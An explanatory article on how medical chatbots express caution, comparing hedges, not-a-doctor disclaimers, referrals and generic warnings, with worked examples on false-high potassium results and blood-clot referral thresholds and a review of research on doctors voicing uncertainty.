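# Hedged language and "I am not a doctor" disclaimers in medical chatbots

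## Medical questions to chatbots, and the ways a chatbot can express caution

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what a user types. The same program can draft a cover letter, explain a cholesterol result or suggest what a rash might be. Medical answers carry a particular risk because the person asking usually cannot check them and may act on them right away.

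A chatbot can express caution in a medical answer by wording a claim tentatively, stating that it is not a doctor, or referring the user to one. The company can also print a standing warning beneath every reply. These measures serve different purposes, and researchers have mostly tested them separately, though people often call all of them "disclaimers".

### How many people ask, and about what

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of American adults ask chatbots health questions, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Most users seem satisfied with the information, which 47% call extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful,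 and 5% not too helpful or worse.

Other polls covering different time spans found similar results. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in February and March that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In another KFF (2026) poll, published in June, 29% reported using it for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

How much a cautious answer helps people depends partly on why they asked a chatbot. In KFF's spring poll, 65% of AI health users named speed as a major reason, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. But 19% could not afford to see a provider, and 18% (38% of those under 30) had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. "See your doctor" is awkward advice for these people, who turned to the chatbot partly because they could not see one.

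The companies' own counts are far larger because they cover the whole world. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported over 230 million people a week in January, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million in July. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) adds that healthcare makes up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* says the company's consumer products answer over 50 million health questions a day. OpenAI's category is wide and includes insurance, diet and preparation for appointments, so the number of people asking about something as pressing as a sick child must be much smaller.

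In 2026 the companies also began to offer dedicated health products. IAPP's *The health AI agent rush* lists five launches between January and March: ChatGPT Health, Claude for Healthcare, Amazon's Health AI, Copilot Health and Perplexity Health. Google's Health Coach, built on its Gemini models, can summarise medical records. OpenAI at first kept its health product in a separate space inside ChatGPT, but found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. Any caution that existed only in that space would have missed most of those conversations. In July OpenAI opened a version to US adults that works across ordinary chats.

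### One question, five kinds of statement

A parent might tell a chatbot that their eighteen-month-old daughter has had a high fever for three days and has woken up with pink spots on her chest, and ask what it is. The chatbot could give any one of the following five responses.

| Kind of statement | Sample wording | Should it change if the symptoms change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm claim | "This is roseola, a common virus in toddlers. It clears up by itself." | Yes |
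| Hedge | "This is probably roseola, though a few other infections look much the same." | Yes |
| Not-a-doctor disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and I'm not qualified to give medical advice." | No |
| Referral | "Have a doctor look at her today." | Yes |
| Generic notice | "AI can make mistakes." | No |

The firm claim gives the parent a diagnosis, and its tone suggests that no real doubt remains. The hedge gives the same diagnosis with a rough measure of the doubt. Of the five, only the hedge can show the parent that this particular claim is uncertain while another in the same answer is well supported. This works only if the wording varies, because "may" gives the parent no information when a chatbot puts it in front of everything, including the statement that toddlers get fevers.

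The parent learns from the not-a-doctor disclaimer that no clinician wrote the answer, but learns nothing about the rash, because the disclaimer is true whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. An overconfident answer can also include the disclaimer, as in "I'm not a doctor, but this is definitely roseola," which has no hedge.

A referral is advice about what to do and how soon. It is sometimes a sign of doubt, but a doctor who is nearly sure that a rash is harmless may still want to see the child, because the rare alternative is meningitis. A referral can be firm, as in "go to an emergency department now". It can also come with a condition, such as going at once if the spots stay visible when the parent presses a clear glass against them, which can be a sign of a dangerous bloodstream infection. Doctors call this safety-netting, which means telling patients what to watch for and when to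 come back in case the likely explanation is wrong.

Another form of caution is the generic notice, a fixed line in the interface. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes brief warnings of this sort as the common practice among chatbot products. The parent learns from the notice that the program sometimes makes mistakes, but not whether it has made one in this answer. The same line also appears under answers that have nothing to do with medicine, such as recipes.

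Real text tends to mix these kinds of caution. In its July announcement, OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" (a generic notice), that it does not replace the judgment of medical professionals (close to a not-a-doctor disclaimer), and that users should discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider (a referral). The January announcement describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which is closest to a disclaimer but concerns what the product is for.

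The kinds of caution also change independently over time. AI companies have largely stopped adding not-a-doctor disclaimers, according to O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. Meanwhile, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models became more likely to hedge and ask follow-up questions. Counting all of these behaviors as "caution" would make it hard to tell whether chatbots had become more or less cautious.

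### What a doctor has that a chatbot usually lacks

The chatbot usually has only what the parent types, perhaps with a photograph. A pediatrician seeing the same child can press on the spots, look into her throat, check for a stiff neck and notice whether she is playing or lying limp. The clinic's record shows her vaccinations, earlier illnesses and medicines. If doubt remains, the doctor can order a blood test and phone the parents the next day to check on her. The doctor is also legally responsible for careless treatment and can lose their licence.

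Medical knowledge is not on that list, and by now it probably shouldn't be. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those replies with the models' replies, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' answers. It also found fewer cases in which the model missed a warning sign, left out a needed referral or failed to ask for missing context.

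Both the physicians and the model answered in writing, so the physicians could not examine the child, order a test or schedule a follow-up appointment. The comparison therefore removed most of what distinguishes a doctor from a chatbot and left the part that a language model does best. It is good evidence that the model can write a better reply than a physician who has only the same conversation to go on, but it does not show how the model compares with a physician who can examine the patient.

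Most of the remaining gaps have little to do with how much the model knows. A better model can ask better questions and have the parent do a small part of the physical examination ("do the spots fade when you press on them?"), but the parent has to do it properly and describe the result well. Even a model that had mastered all of medicine couldn't draw blood. It also wouldn't have a medical licence or a doctor's legal responsibility, which depend on the law. Follow-up is partly a question of product design, since a company could have its chatbot send a message the next morning, though a message can't fully replace a second examination.

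Chatbots' lack of access to medical records is the gap that is narrowing. In the July version of ChatGPT's health features, users can connect Apple Health and medical records from supported US hospital systems, and the chatbot can then compare a new lab result with earlier ones. This helps because a single value often means little without the previous ones. OpenAI cautions that connected information may be incomplete or out of date. For example, a medicine can stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Few people had shared such information by early 2026. In KFF's spring poll, 13% of all adults had ever entered personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool. A connected record would help the parent in the example only if it were the child's.

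Some companies narrow other gaps by giving users access to clinicians. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, compared five of these products. Amazon's assistant can book an appointment or pass the user to a provider at One Medical, the chain of clinics that Amazon owns. At Verily, a sister company of Google, licensed providers review users' records and make recommendations. To connect users with clinicians, Copilot Health provides only a searchable directory. In all of these products, only the clinician has a licence and can examine the user, so the products narrow the gap by making a doctor easier to reach.

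The phrase "I'm not a doctor" covers all these differences, so the reader has to guess which of them matters for the question at hand. Often none matters much. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the American Academy of Family Physicians points to low-stakes uses that suit a chatbot well, such as translating medical jargon and preparing questions for a visit. With a rash, the missing examination matters a great deal, and it would be more useful to say that nobody has looked at or touched the spots.

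### Calibration, triage, trust and reliance

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated speaker makes claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of them turn out to be true (a later section gives the formula). Calibration describes many claims taken together, so no single answer can show it. If the parent reads "probably roseola" and the child has something else, the chatbot may still be well calibrated, because "probably" allows for some errors. Calibrated language applies the same idea to everyday wording, so that claims more likely to be right are worded more strongly.

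Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Telling the parent of a child with meningitis to wait a few days is undertriage, because it directs the patient to less urgent care than she needs. Overtriage directs a patient to more urgent care than necessary, such as sending a child with roseola to the emergency department at two in the morning. Undertriage is more dangerous, but overtriage also does harm, because the family loses a night and perhaps pays a large bill, and the emergency department has one more patient to see.

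Overreliance and underreliance describe what the reader does with an answer. A parent relies too much by accepting a chatbot's wrong diagnosis of roseola, and too little by dismissing a correct warning to go to hospital because it came from a chatbot. Underreliance can do just as much damage. Overreliance is also distinct from bad triage, which is an error in the advice itself. Bad advice generally causes harm only when the reader relies on it, so a parent who ignores a mistaken reassurance and goes to the clinic anyway avoids the harm.

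Reliance is also different from trust. Zhou and colleagues follow Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is a broad impression of a system, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it, and that decision also depends on how confident they are in their own judgment and what alternatives they have. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. They also warn that lowering trust may not make people better at telling when to rely on a chatbot, and could lead them to avoid it altogether.

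Polls measure some attitudes and some actions. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% told KFF that they trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Of the same users, 58% later followed up with a doctor. Tiffany Davis, a Texan whom the Associated Press interviewed for PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026), relies on ChatGPT, whether or not she would say she trusts it, because she asks it about symptoms from her weight-loss injections and doesn't call her doctor.

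Whether she relies on ChatGPT too much depends on whether its answers to her are right, which a poll can't determine. In KFF's figures, a user who stayed home on good advice looks the same as one who stayed home with a missed infection. To count overreliance, a researcher has to know which answers were wrong. Researchers usually do this by choosing questions with established answers, or by writing the chatbot's replies in advance and including deliberate errors.

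## The arguments for and against cautious wording, worked through with numbers

Arithmetic can settle part of the dispute over cautious wording without any experiment. Blood tests are a good first example because laboratories count their mistakes, which gives some idea of how often a frightening result is false.

### A potassium result that is probably wrong

A man who feels well asks a chatbot what his routine blood test result means. The potassium reading is 6.8 millimoles per litre, and the normal range ends at about 5. A level this high can disrupt the heart's rhythm and stop it, but a damaged sample can produce the same reading in someone whose potassium is normal.

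The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 well people who take the test, 2 truly have potassium this high. Another 10 get an equally high reading only because blood cells broke open in the sample. Since 2 of the 12 high readings are real, the chance that this man's reading is real is about 17%.

Diseased kidneys clear potassium poorly. Of 1,000 people with kidney disease, suppose that 50 truly have a dangerous level, while damaged samples give another 10 a false one, as before. The chance that a high reading is real is now 50/60, or 83%. In both cases the sum is:

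chance that a high reading is real = true highs ÷ (true highs + false highs)

It is therefore correct to tell the well man "It's probably a lab error", since that holds for five of every six people in his position, but "Ignore it" is bad advice because the sixth could die. The British guideline *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) recommends urgent hospital assessment for anyone outside hospital with a reading of 6.5 or more, a repeat test within a day for 6.0 to 6.4, and a repeat within three days for 5.5 to 5.9. GPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians, advises sending patients with a suspected false reading to hospital so that staff can verify the result. Even experienced doctors can't tell from the number whether the danger is real. Bott writes in *Hyperkalaemia* that a reading of 7.5 might be a harmless artefact or might be about to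 kill the patient.

A chatbot could answer in these three ways:

| Answer | To the well man | To someone with kidney disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | "This is a lab error. You can ignore it." | "Your potassium is dangerously high. Go to hospital now." |
| Blanket-hedged | "This may be high potassium or it may be an error. You may wish to consult a professional." | The same words |
| Calibrated | "Go to hospital today for a repeat test. The reading is probably false, but there's about a one-in-six chance that it's real, and a real one can stop your heart." | "Go to hospital now. This is probably real, though a repeat test should confirm it." |

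Each firm diagnosis is right five times in six, but the man told he is well isn't warned of the one-in-six chance that his diagnosis is wrong. The blanket-hedged answer is never false, but both patients get the same one, even though one patient is five times as likely as the other to have a real emergency.

The calibrated answers give the two people opposite hedges but nearly the same referral. Although both end up in hospital, the hedge can still affect how frightened they are and what happens after they arrive. Insulin is the most effective emergency treatment for high potassium, but it has caused low blood sugar at a rate Alfonzo and colleagues call unacceptable. A patient who knows that the potassium reading may be false has a reason to ask for a second test before treatment. The hospital should run one regardless, so this gain may be small. A frightened reader might also stop at "probably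 false" and stay home, which is why the calibrated answer puts the advice to go to hospital first.

### How blood samples go wrong

Only about 1% of the body's potassium lies outside its cells, and the test measures potassium in the fluid part of the blood. If even a few cells in the sample break, the potassium they release raises the reading. The *European survey on preanalytical sample handling* attributes most of this breakage, called haemolysis, to poor handling outside the laboratory. Typical causes are a difficult needle insertion, a tight tourniquet or rough transport.

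Cells can also leak potassium without breaking, because cold slows the membrane pump that keeps it inside. *Spurious Hyperkalemia Without Hemolysis* (Umińska, Wieczorek-Breitzke and Ćwiklińska, 2026) describes a healthy 63-year-old man whose potassium reading was 6.4 at a check-up and 5.1 the next day. The weather was hot, and the clinic had been refrigerating its samples until the courier came. To test whether this explained the high reading, the researchers stored blood from 34 other patients for eight hours. Potassium rose by about 20% in the refrigerated samples and by 3% at room temperature. They had no kidney tests or heart tracing for the man himself, so refrigeration is the likely but unproven cause.

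Winter has a similar effect. The Bennett Institute's *OpenPathology* (2019) shows one English practice where about 1% of potassium results were high in summer, compared with over 8% in some winter months. If the summer rate is the true one, seven of every eight high results in those months were false. The institute warns that this assumption may be wrong, but practices that spun their samples in a centrifuge, which separates the cells from the fluid, had no seasonal pattern. A chatbot can check the date, but not whether the clinic has a centrifuge.

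Laboratory errors are rare overall. Lin, in *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors*, counted 87,317 among 37.7 million results from one American laboratory, or 0.23% of results and about 0.79% of specimens. Of these errors, 98.4% arose before the analysis and only 451 during it. Haemolysis accounted for 69.6% of the total. Other counts vary widely because researchers define errors differently. *Evaluation of pre-analytical errors using six sigma metrics* reports 0.7% for an Indian hospital and quotes a range of 0.1% to 9.3% from earlier work. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics* reports 12.44% for an Ethiopian hospital, but it also looked for request forms without an address or a signature, even though a missing signature doesn't change a blood count.

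The man with the 6.8 needs a different number. An error rate of 0.23% sounds like a reason to believe the result, but dangerous potassium is also rare in well people, and what matters is how many of the high readings are false. Two studies estimated this by looking at repeat tests:

- *Prevalence and factors associated with false hyperkalaemia in Asians in primary care* covers outpatients in Singapore with readings above 5.5. Of the 1,575 who had a valid repeat test, 86.4% turned out normal within eight days.
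- Stephan, Riede and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperkalemia or Not?*, studied 2,440 emergency patients in Basel with readings of 5.0 or more. On a repeat the same day, 35% were normal.

Emergency patients are sicker, so more of their high readings are real, just as in the kidney example. Neither figure is exact, because some of the Singapore patients may have had high potassium and recovered within the week, and Stephan and colleagues point out that a second sample can be wrong too. Both studies also include many readings far milder than 6.8. A chatbot that quoted "86% likely to be false" to someone in an emergency department would be using a figure from a different group of patients.

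The Singapore figure happens to be close to the invented one, in which 83% of the well people's high readings were false. But the Singapore researchers had excluded haemolysed samples, so broken cells can't explain their result. Delay explains some of it, since samples that read 6.0 or more had waited 50 minutes longer on average than those below 5.1. *Practical recommendations for managing hemolyzed samples in clinical chemistry testing* advises laboratories to withhold results that haemolysis has distorted and to ask for a new sample. Where a laboratory does this, a reading that reaches a patient's phone has already passed a check for broken cells, so a false high is more likely to come from time in a refrigerator or a courier's van than from damage by the needle.

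The gap between well people and kidney patients is real but smaller than in the example. Alfonzo and colleagues cite readings above 5.5 in 0.49% of the general population and 4.2% of people with chronic kidney disease. With 4.9 and 42 true highs per 1,000, and the same 10 false ones, the chance that a high reading is real is 33% for the well man and 81% for the kidney patient. The well man's reading is still probably false, but his chance of a real emergency is double what it was in the example.

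False alarms also do harm. The Bennett Institute quotes a doctor's account of a woman whom a hospital called in over a potassium reading of 6.1. Her repeat test was normal, but by then a blood marker of kidney function had worsened, probably because the disruption to her day had left her dehydrated. The hospital admitted her for acute kidney injury.

### When the chance is high enough to see a doctor

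Someone deciding whether to see a doctor has to weigh the chance of serious illness against the cost of going. Call the chance *p*, the cost of a visit *C*, and the loss that prompt care would avert if the illness is there *L*. Going costs *C* for certain. Staying home costs *p* × *L* on average. It makes sense to go when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the test is worth doing. A person at home faces the same kind of choice earlier, with a visit to the doctor in place of the test.

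A sore calf is usually caused by a strained muscle but occasionally by a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a visit to the doctor costs $200 in fees and lost wages, and that prompt treatment of a clot prevents harm worth $20,000. The threshold for a visit is then 200 ÷ 20,000, or a 1% chance of a clot. Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about a sore calf have a clot. By asking a few questions, the chatbot identifies 100 people whose leg has swollen after surgery or a long flight, and 18 of them (18%) have a clot. Of the other 900, 2 (about 0.2%) have one.

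| Advice, if everyone follows it | Visits | Clots without prompt care | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stay at home" to everyone | 0 | 20 | $400,000 |
| "See a doctor" to everyone | 1,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| "See a doctor" to the 100 only | 100 | 2 | $60,000 |

Selective advice is far cheaper even though it misses two clots, and safety-netting could catch those. With a warning such as "Go in if the leg swells or you get short of breath," the other 898 people don't have to do anything unless they develop one of those symptoms.

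Putting "See a doctor" on every answer would be better than silence here if everyone obeyed, but not everyone will. If a random half of them go, the visits cost $100,000 and the ten missed clots cost $200,000. The advice can't help readers decide whether to go, because people with clots and people without them get it equally often. It multiplies the odds of a clot by one, so a reader whose probability of a clot was 2% before reading it is still at 2% afterwards.

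Uniform advice does no harm when everyone who gets it is on the same side of the threshold. In the potassium example, if a hospital check costs $1,000 and prompt care prevents a loss of $100,000, the threshold is again 1%. Both patients are far above it, so "Go to hospital" is right for both.

The threshold also depends on the person. For someone without insurance who would pay $1,000 to have the calf examined, it rises from 1% to 5%. At a 3% chance, the formula favors a visit for the insured person but not for the uninsured one, solely because of the price. The user knows what a visit would cost them, including childcare and lost pay, and the chatbot doesn't. Telling the user "about 3 in 100" lets them weigh the risk against that cost, which they can't do with "you may wish to consult a professional".

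### Reasons to say "I'm not a doctor"

The simplest argument for a disclaimer is honesty. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. The strength of this argument depends on what the user would otherwise believe. It is rather weak for someone who types a question into ChatGPT, because they already know that no doctor is replying. It is very strong for people who may not know, such as someone using a chatbot with a human name and a white coat in its profile picture, or someone reading an answer that a cousin pasted into a family chat. Honesty is also an argument against one common disclaimer. When "I'm not qualified to give medical advice" comes just before three paragraphs of medical advice, the reader has to guess which part to take seriously.

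Another argument for cautious wording is that a chatbot can't examine anyone. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports a study by Roxana Daneshjou's team at Stanford, who argue that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. That can be true however much the model knows. The man with the 6.8, for example, needs a second blood sample and a heart tracing, but a doctor answering him by email couldn't provide those either. As with the rash that nobody had touched, this is an argument for naming the missing evidence, in this case a repeat test.

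No wording can make a chatbot accountable. Doctors answer for careless treatment, so a patient can reasonably count on them to take more care. A user who knows that a chatbot lacks this accountability has a reason to get a second opinion before a big decision, but the lack of accountability doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Inquirer that its usage policy treats diagnosis and patient care as high-risk and requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted decisions. That requirement makes sense in a clinic, but people using a chatbot on their own have to find a reviewer themselves, and a referral helps them do that more than a disclaimer does.

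The remaining argument is that people mistake fluency for expertise. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospital system, told the Inquirer that chatbots mostly match patterns and struggle when information is scarce. This looks dated as a general verdict, since physicians in OpenAI's comparison preferred a model's written replies to those of other physicians. But scarce information is still a problem, because a chatbot can write just as smoothly about a patient it knows almost nothing about. According to a summary by MIT Media Lab, its researcher Pat Pataranutaporn warns that people may trust health information too easily when disclaimers are missing.

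If so, a disclaimer should make readers warier, and a later section covers the experiments on whether it does. But warier readers can also reject more right answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and a disclaimer cuts the share that users act on from 90% to 70%, for right and wrong answers alike. Users then act on 20 fewer wrong answers and 180 fewer right ones, so the disclaimer does more good than harm only if acting on a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for chest pain, but probably not for a question about hay fever tablets. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises to 49 times, so general wariness becomes less worthwhile as models improve.

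Hedging could work better if it were stronger on answers that are more likely to be wrong. If users then acted on 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they would act on 50 fewer wrong answers and 45 fewer right ones than with no disclaimer.

### Objections to a constant warning, and some replies

The main objection to disclaimers follows from that arithmetic. A sentence that appears under every answer can't help readers tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Defenders reasonably reply that a disclaimer doesn't need to vary, because it states a fact that is true of every answer. A "no lifeguard on duty" sign is the same on calm days and rough ones, and it still helps parents decide whether to let their children swim. The objection shows only that a disclaimer can't replace a hedge, which is meant to tell readers how uncertain a particular answer is.

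However, this reply weakens the case for repeating the disclaimer. A fact that doesn't change needs to be stated only once, or wherever a user might not know it. The twentieth repetition seems to add nothing for someone who understood the first.

Repeating the disclaimer may even do harm if readers learn to skip it. This seems plausible from everyday experience with cookie banners and safety announcements. Someone who has seen the same disclaimer under two hundred answers about recipes and headaches is unlikely to pause over it under the potassium result. A company could show it only on risky answers, but users might take its absence to mean that an answer is safe. The disclaimer would then be a crude hedge, and the company would have to place it accurately.

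Critics also suspect that disclaimers protect the company more than the user. "This is not medical advice" may help shift blame if something goes wrong, and a line written for that purpose tends to be broad and vague. But companies can also profit from leaving disclaimers out. Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell that dropping them makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases usage. Since companies can gain either way, their motives are a poorer guide to a disclaimer's value than what a sensible reader would do differently after reading it. For most people who already know they are using a chatbot, "I'm not a doctor" changes very little compared with "get this test repeated today."

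Another objection is that some users, including some in KFF's spring poll, have no doctor to go to. This applies more to referrals than to disclaimers, which don't tell anyone to see a doctor. The objection is strong for the 900 people with an ordinary sore calf, who would pay a doctor a lot to learn that they have pulled a muscle.

A chatbot is no more reliable for people who have no doctor, though, and they have the most to lose from a confident wrong answer because nobody will catch the mistake. More than other users, they need to know how likely the bad explanation is, which signs would make it more or less likely, and whether a pharmacist or a nurse helpline could answer the question for less money. Sometimes they also need to hear that a visit is worth a bill they will struggle to pay. A one-in-six chance of averting a $100,000 loss is worth about $17,000, so the man with the 6.8 should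 be willing to pay up to that much to have his blood tested again.

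## What happens when human doctors say they are unsure

Doctors often tell patients that they are unsure. *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (Gordon et al., 2000) analysed audiotapes of 216 patients' visits to 43 physicians at an American clinic, and found that the physicians voiced uncertainty in 71% of the visits. Researchers have studied how patients react since at least the 1980s, but they have mostly measured whether patients like and trust the doctor, and rarely whether that trust is deserved or whether the patients end up healthier. A fall in trust is not always a bad result, since a patient whose doctor is guessing should probably trust the diagnosis a bit less.

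### Saying "I'm not sure"

In experiments, patients tend to rate doctors lower for openly admitting doubt. In *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988) showed 304 patients waiting for clinic appointments one of five videotapes. In each, a woman with a heart murmur asks whether she needs antibiotics before dental work, and the doctor prescribes them. The tapes differ for only one minute. The patients rated the doctor from 1 to 7.

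| What the doctor does before prescribing | Mean satisfaction |
| --- | --- |
| Shows no doubt | 5.2 |
| Leaves the room for a minute without saying why | 5.2 |
| Says he is unsure, then tells her she has "nothing to lose" | 4.8 |
| Says he is unsure, then looks it up in a textbook | 4.6 |
| Says he is unsure, then checks a computer | 5.0 |

The largest gap, 0.6 points, is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the ratings, so it is noticeable but not huge. Which tape people watched explained only 7% of the variation in their ratings. The second row shows an uncomfortable result. A doctor who leaves the room to check a book loses no points, but one who opens the same book in front of the patient gets the lowest score.

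In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and Menon, 2018), 71 parents each read one of three versions of a consultation about a child with three weeks of stomach pain. The doctor either said he was "not sure" of the diagnosis, listed several possible causes, or named the "most likely" one. Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor was less competent and trusted him less than the other parents did. With about 24 parents per version, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. It also had no version in which the doctor sounded certain.

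Patients also expect to react badly. Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, review 19 studies, including Ogden and colleagues' 2002 survey of 66 English GPs and 550 patients. The patients thought hearing "I don't know" would damage their confidence, and by more than the GPs expected. They thought it harmless or even helpful for a GP to look something up in a book or on a computer. The survey conflicts with the textbook result above, possibly because it asked people to predict effects and did not measure them. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* notes this limitation.

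Studies of real visits are more favorable to doctors who admit uncertainty. Dahm and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Epstein and colleagues, who recorded 100 American doctors with actors posing as patients and surveyed 4,746 real patients. Doctors who openly admitted uncertainty did not get lower ratings for trust or knowledge. In Gordon's tapes, patients were more satisfied when the doctor expressed more uncertainty, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the rest of what the doctor said. Doctors who expressed more uncertainty also gave more information and did more to involve the patient.

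The physicians in Gordon's study voiced more uncertainty to patients who were better educated, wanted more information and asked more questions, and these patients may mind uncertainty less. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the wording at random, so they are better evidence about the effect of the words themselves. The recordings better show what happens when a doctor admits doubt during an otherwise good conversation.

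People do not always respond well to expressed uncertainty, however. *Is it good to express uncertainty to a patient?* (Blanch, Hall and colleagues, 2009) analysed 147 videotaped visits between medical students and actors playing patients, and showed some of them to 244 volunteers. The more often a student expressed uncertainty, the less the volunteers liked the student and the less satisfied they were. Students who sound unsure may also be less skilled, so the wording may not be the whole cause.

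Patients may react more to a doctor's non-verbal signs of doubt than to spoken doubt. In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) showed former cancer patients in the Netherlands videos of an oncologist who conveyed high or low uncertainty, either in words or non-verbally. Non-verbal uncertainty lowered trust (a regression coefficient of −0.72) and made participants more inclined to seek a second opinion (0.67). Spoken uncertainty had no detectable effect on either.

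### Naming the possibilities

A doctor can convey doubt without saying "I'm not sure", for example by saying "This is most likely a virus" or by listing three possible causes. In the experiment with parents, these two versions did about equally well, and both did better than "not sure". The parents may have taken the list as a sign of knowledge, since a doctor has to know some medicine to name the alternatives.

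In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025), 111 British adults each watched two versions of a consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one, the doctor discussed what remained uncertain and which serious illnesses were unlikely. In the other, he didn't acknowledge any uncertainty.

About 64% of participants preferred the more uncertain doctor, although his version raised worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. Trust rose by only an estimated 0.17 points, and the 99% confidence interval makes a fall of more than 0.3 points unlikely. Three-quarters of the participants had a university education, so they may have wanted more detail than most patients do.

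People may also have preferred the uncertain doctor for the extra information he gave rather than for his doubt. The most common reason they gave for choosing him was that they wanted to be better informed. But others disliked the same statements. One was nervous to hear that cancer was "unlikely" when the doctor could have said it definitely wasn't cancer.

There is a little evidence that explaining uncertainty improves understanding. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* describes an experiment in which cancer patients had a more realistic idea of how much survival times vary if the doctor discussed that variation explicitly. Better understanding is closer to the purpose of calibrated language than a higher satisfaction score is. The review found eleven publications that advise clinicians to acknowledge uncertainty openly, but only three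 studies with data to support the advice.

Hedged diagnoses may also get patients to talk more. Dahm and colleagues cite an analysis of video recordings of 212 American patients, who gave longer replies when the doctor softened the diagnosis with words such as "probably" or "looks like". A longer reply could include a symptom that changes the diagnosis, but the researchers did not measure whether this happened.

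### Joining the doubt to a plan

Patients seem to tolerate doubt better when the doctor tries to resolve it. In the antibiotic videos, the doctor who checked a computer scored 5.0, not significantly below the doctor who showed no doubt. After Johnson and colleagues adjusted the ratings for how unsure each doctor had seemed, the only remaining difference was between the doctor who showed no doubt and the one who admitted it and prescribed anyway, so patients apparently disliked the unresolved question as well as the doubt. The doctor who checked a textbook is an exception, because that doctor also resolved the question.

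Dahm and colleagues similarly found in the wider literature that patients generally responded well when doctors combined uncertainty with empathy, an explanation of their reasoning and a plan. In one British case, the parents of a wheezing three-year-old were frustrated that nobody could give them a firm diagnosis, but felt reassured after the doctor listened to them and explained the diagnostic process. However, patients in Ogden's survey thought "let's see what happens" would harm their confidence. Waiting is a kind of plan, but that phrase leaves out what the doctor expects to see and when the patient should stop waiting.

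The evidence on offering a plan is weaker than the evidence on saying "I'm not sure". Much of it comes from interviews, case studies and small sets of recordings, and none of the experiments above varied the plan while keeping the doubt the same. A plan plausibly helps, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

Doctors disagree about whether to share their uncertainty with patients. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, some doctors thought openness built trust, while others feared it would make them look incompetent. One saw no point in telling a patient that a normal brain scan might be a false negative, saying, "You need to be confident, and that confidence goes on to your patients."

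### What people hear in "rare", "common" and "likely"

A doctor can't be sure how a patient will interpret even a well-chosen hedge. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand words for probability. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% in one study to 21% in another, and that of "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. Pooling the studies gave averages of about 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely". Individual interpretations vary more widely than these averages.

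On European drug labels, "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%, so a typical reader who takes it to mean 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold. Some of this error can come from how the question is asked, however. When one study made women choose from options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare", which is at the bottom of the official range. People seem to have only a loose idea of what "rare" means and to rely on the available answers when choosing a number.

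This matters for the sore calf in the previous section, where a visit to the doctor was worthwhile if the chance of a clot was above 1%. If told that clots are "rare", someone who takes that to mean 10% should go, but someone who takes it to mean 0.05% should stay at home.

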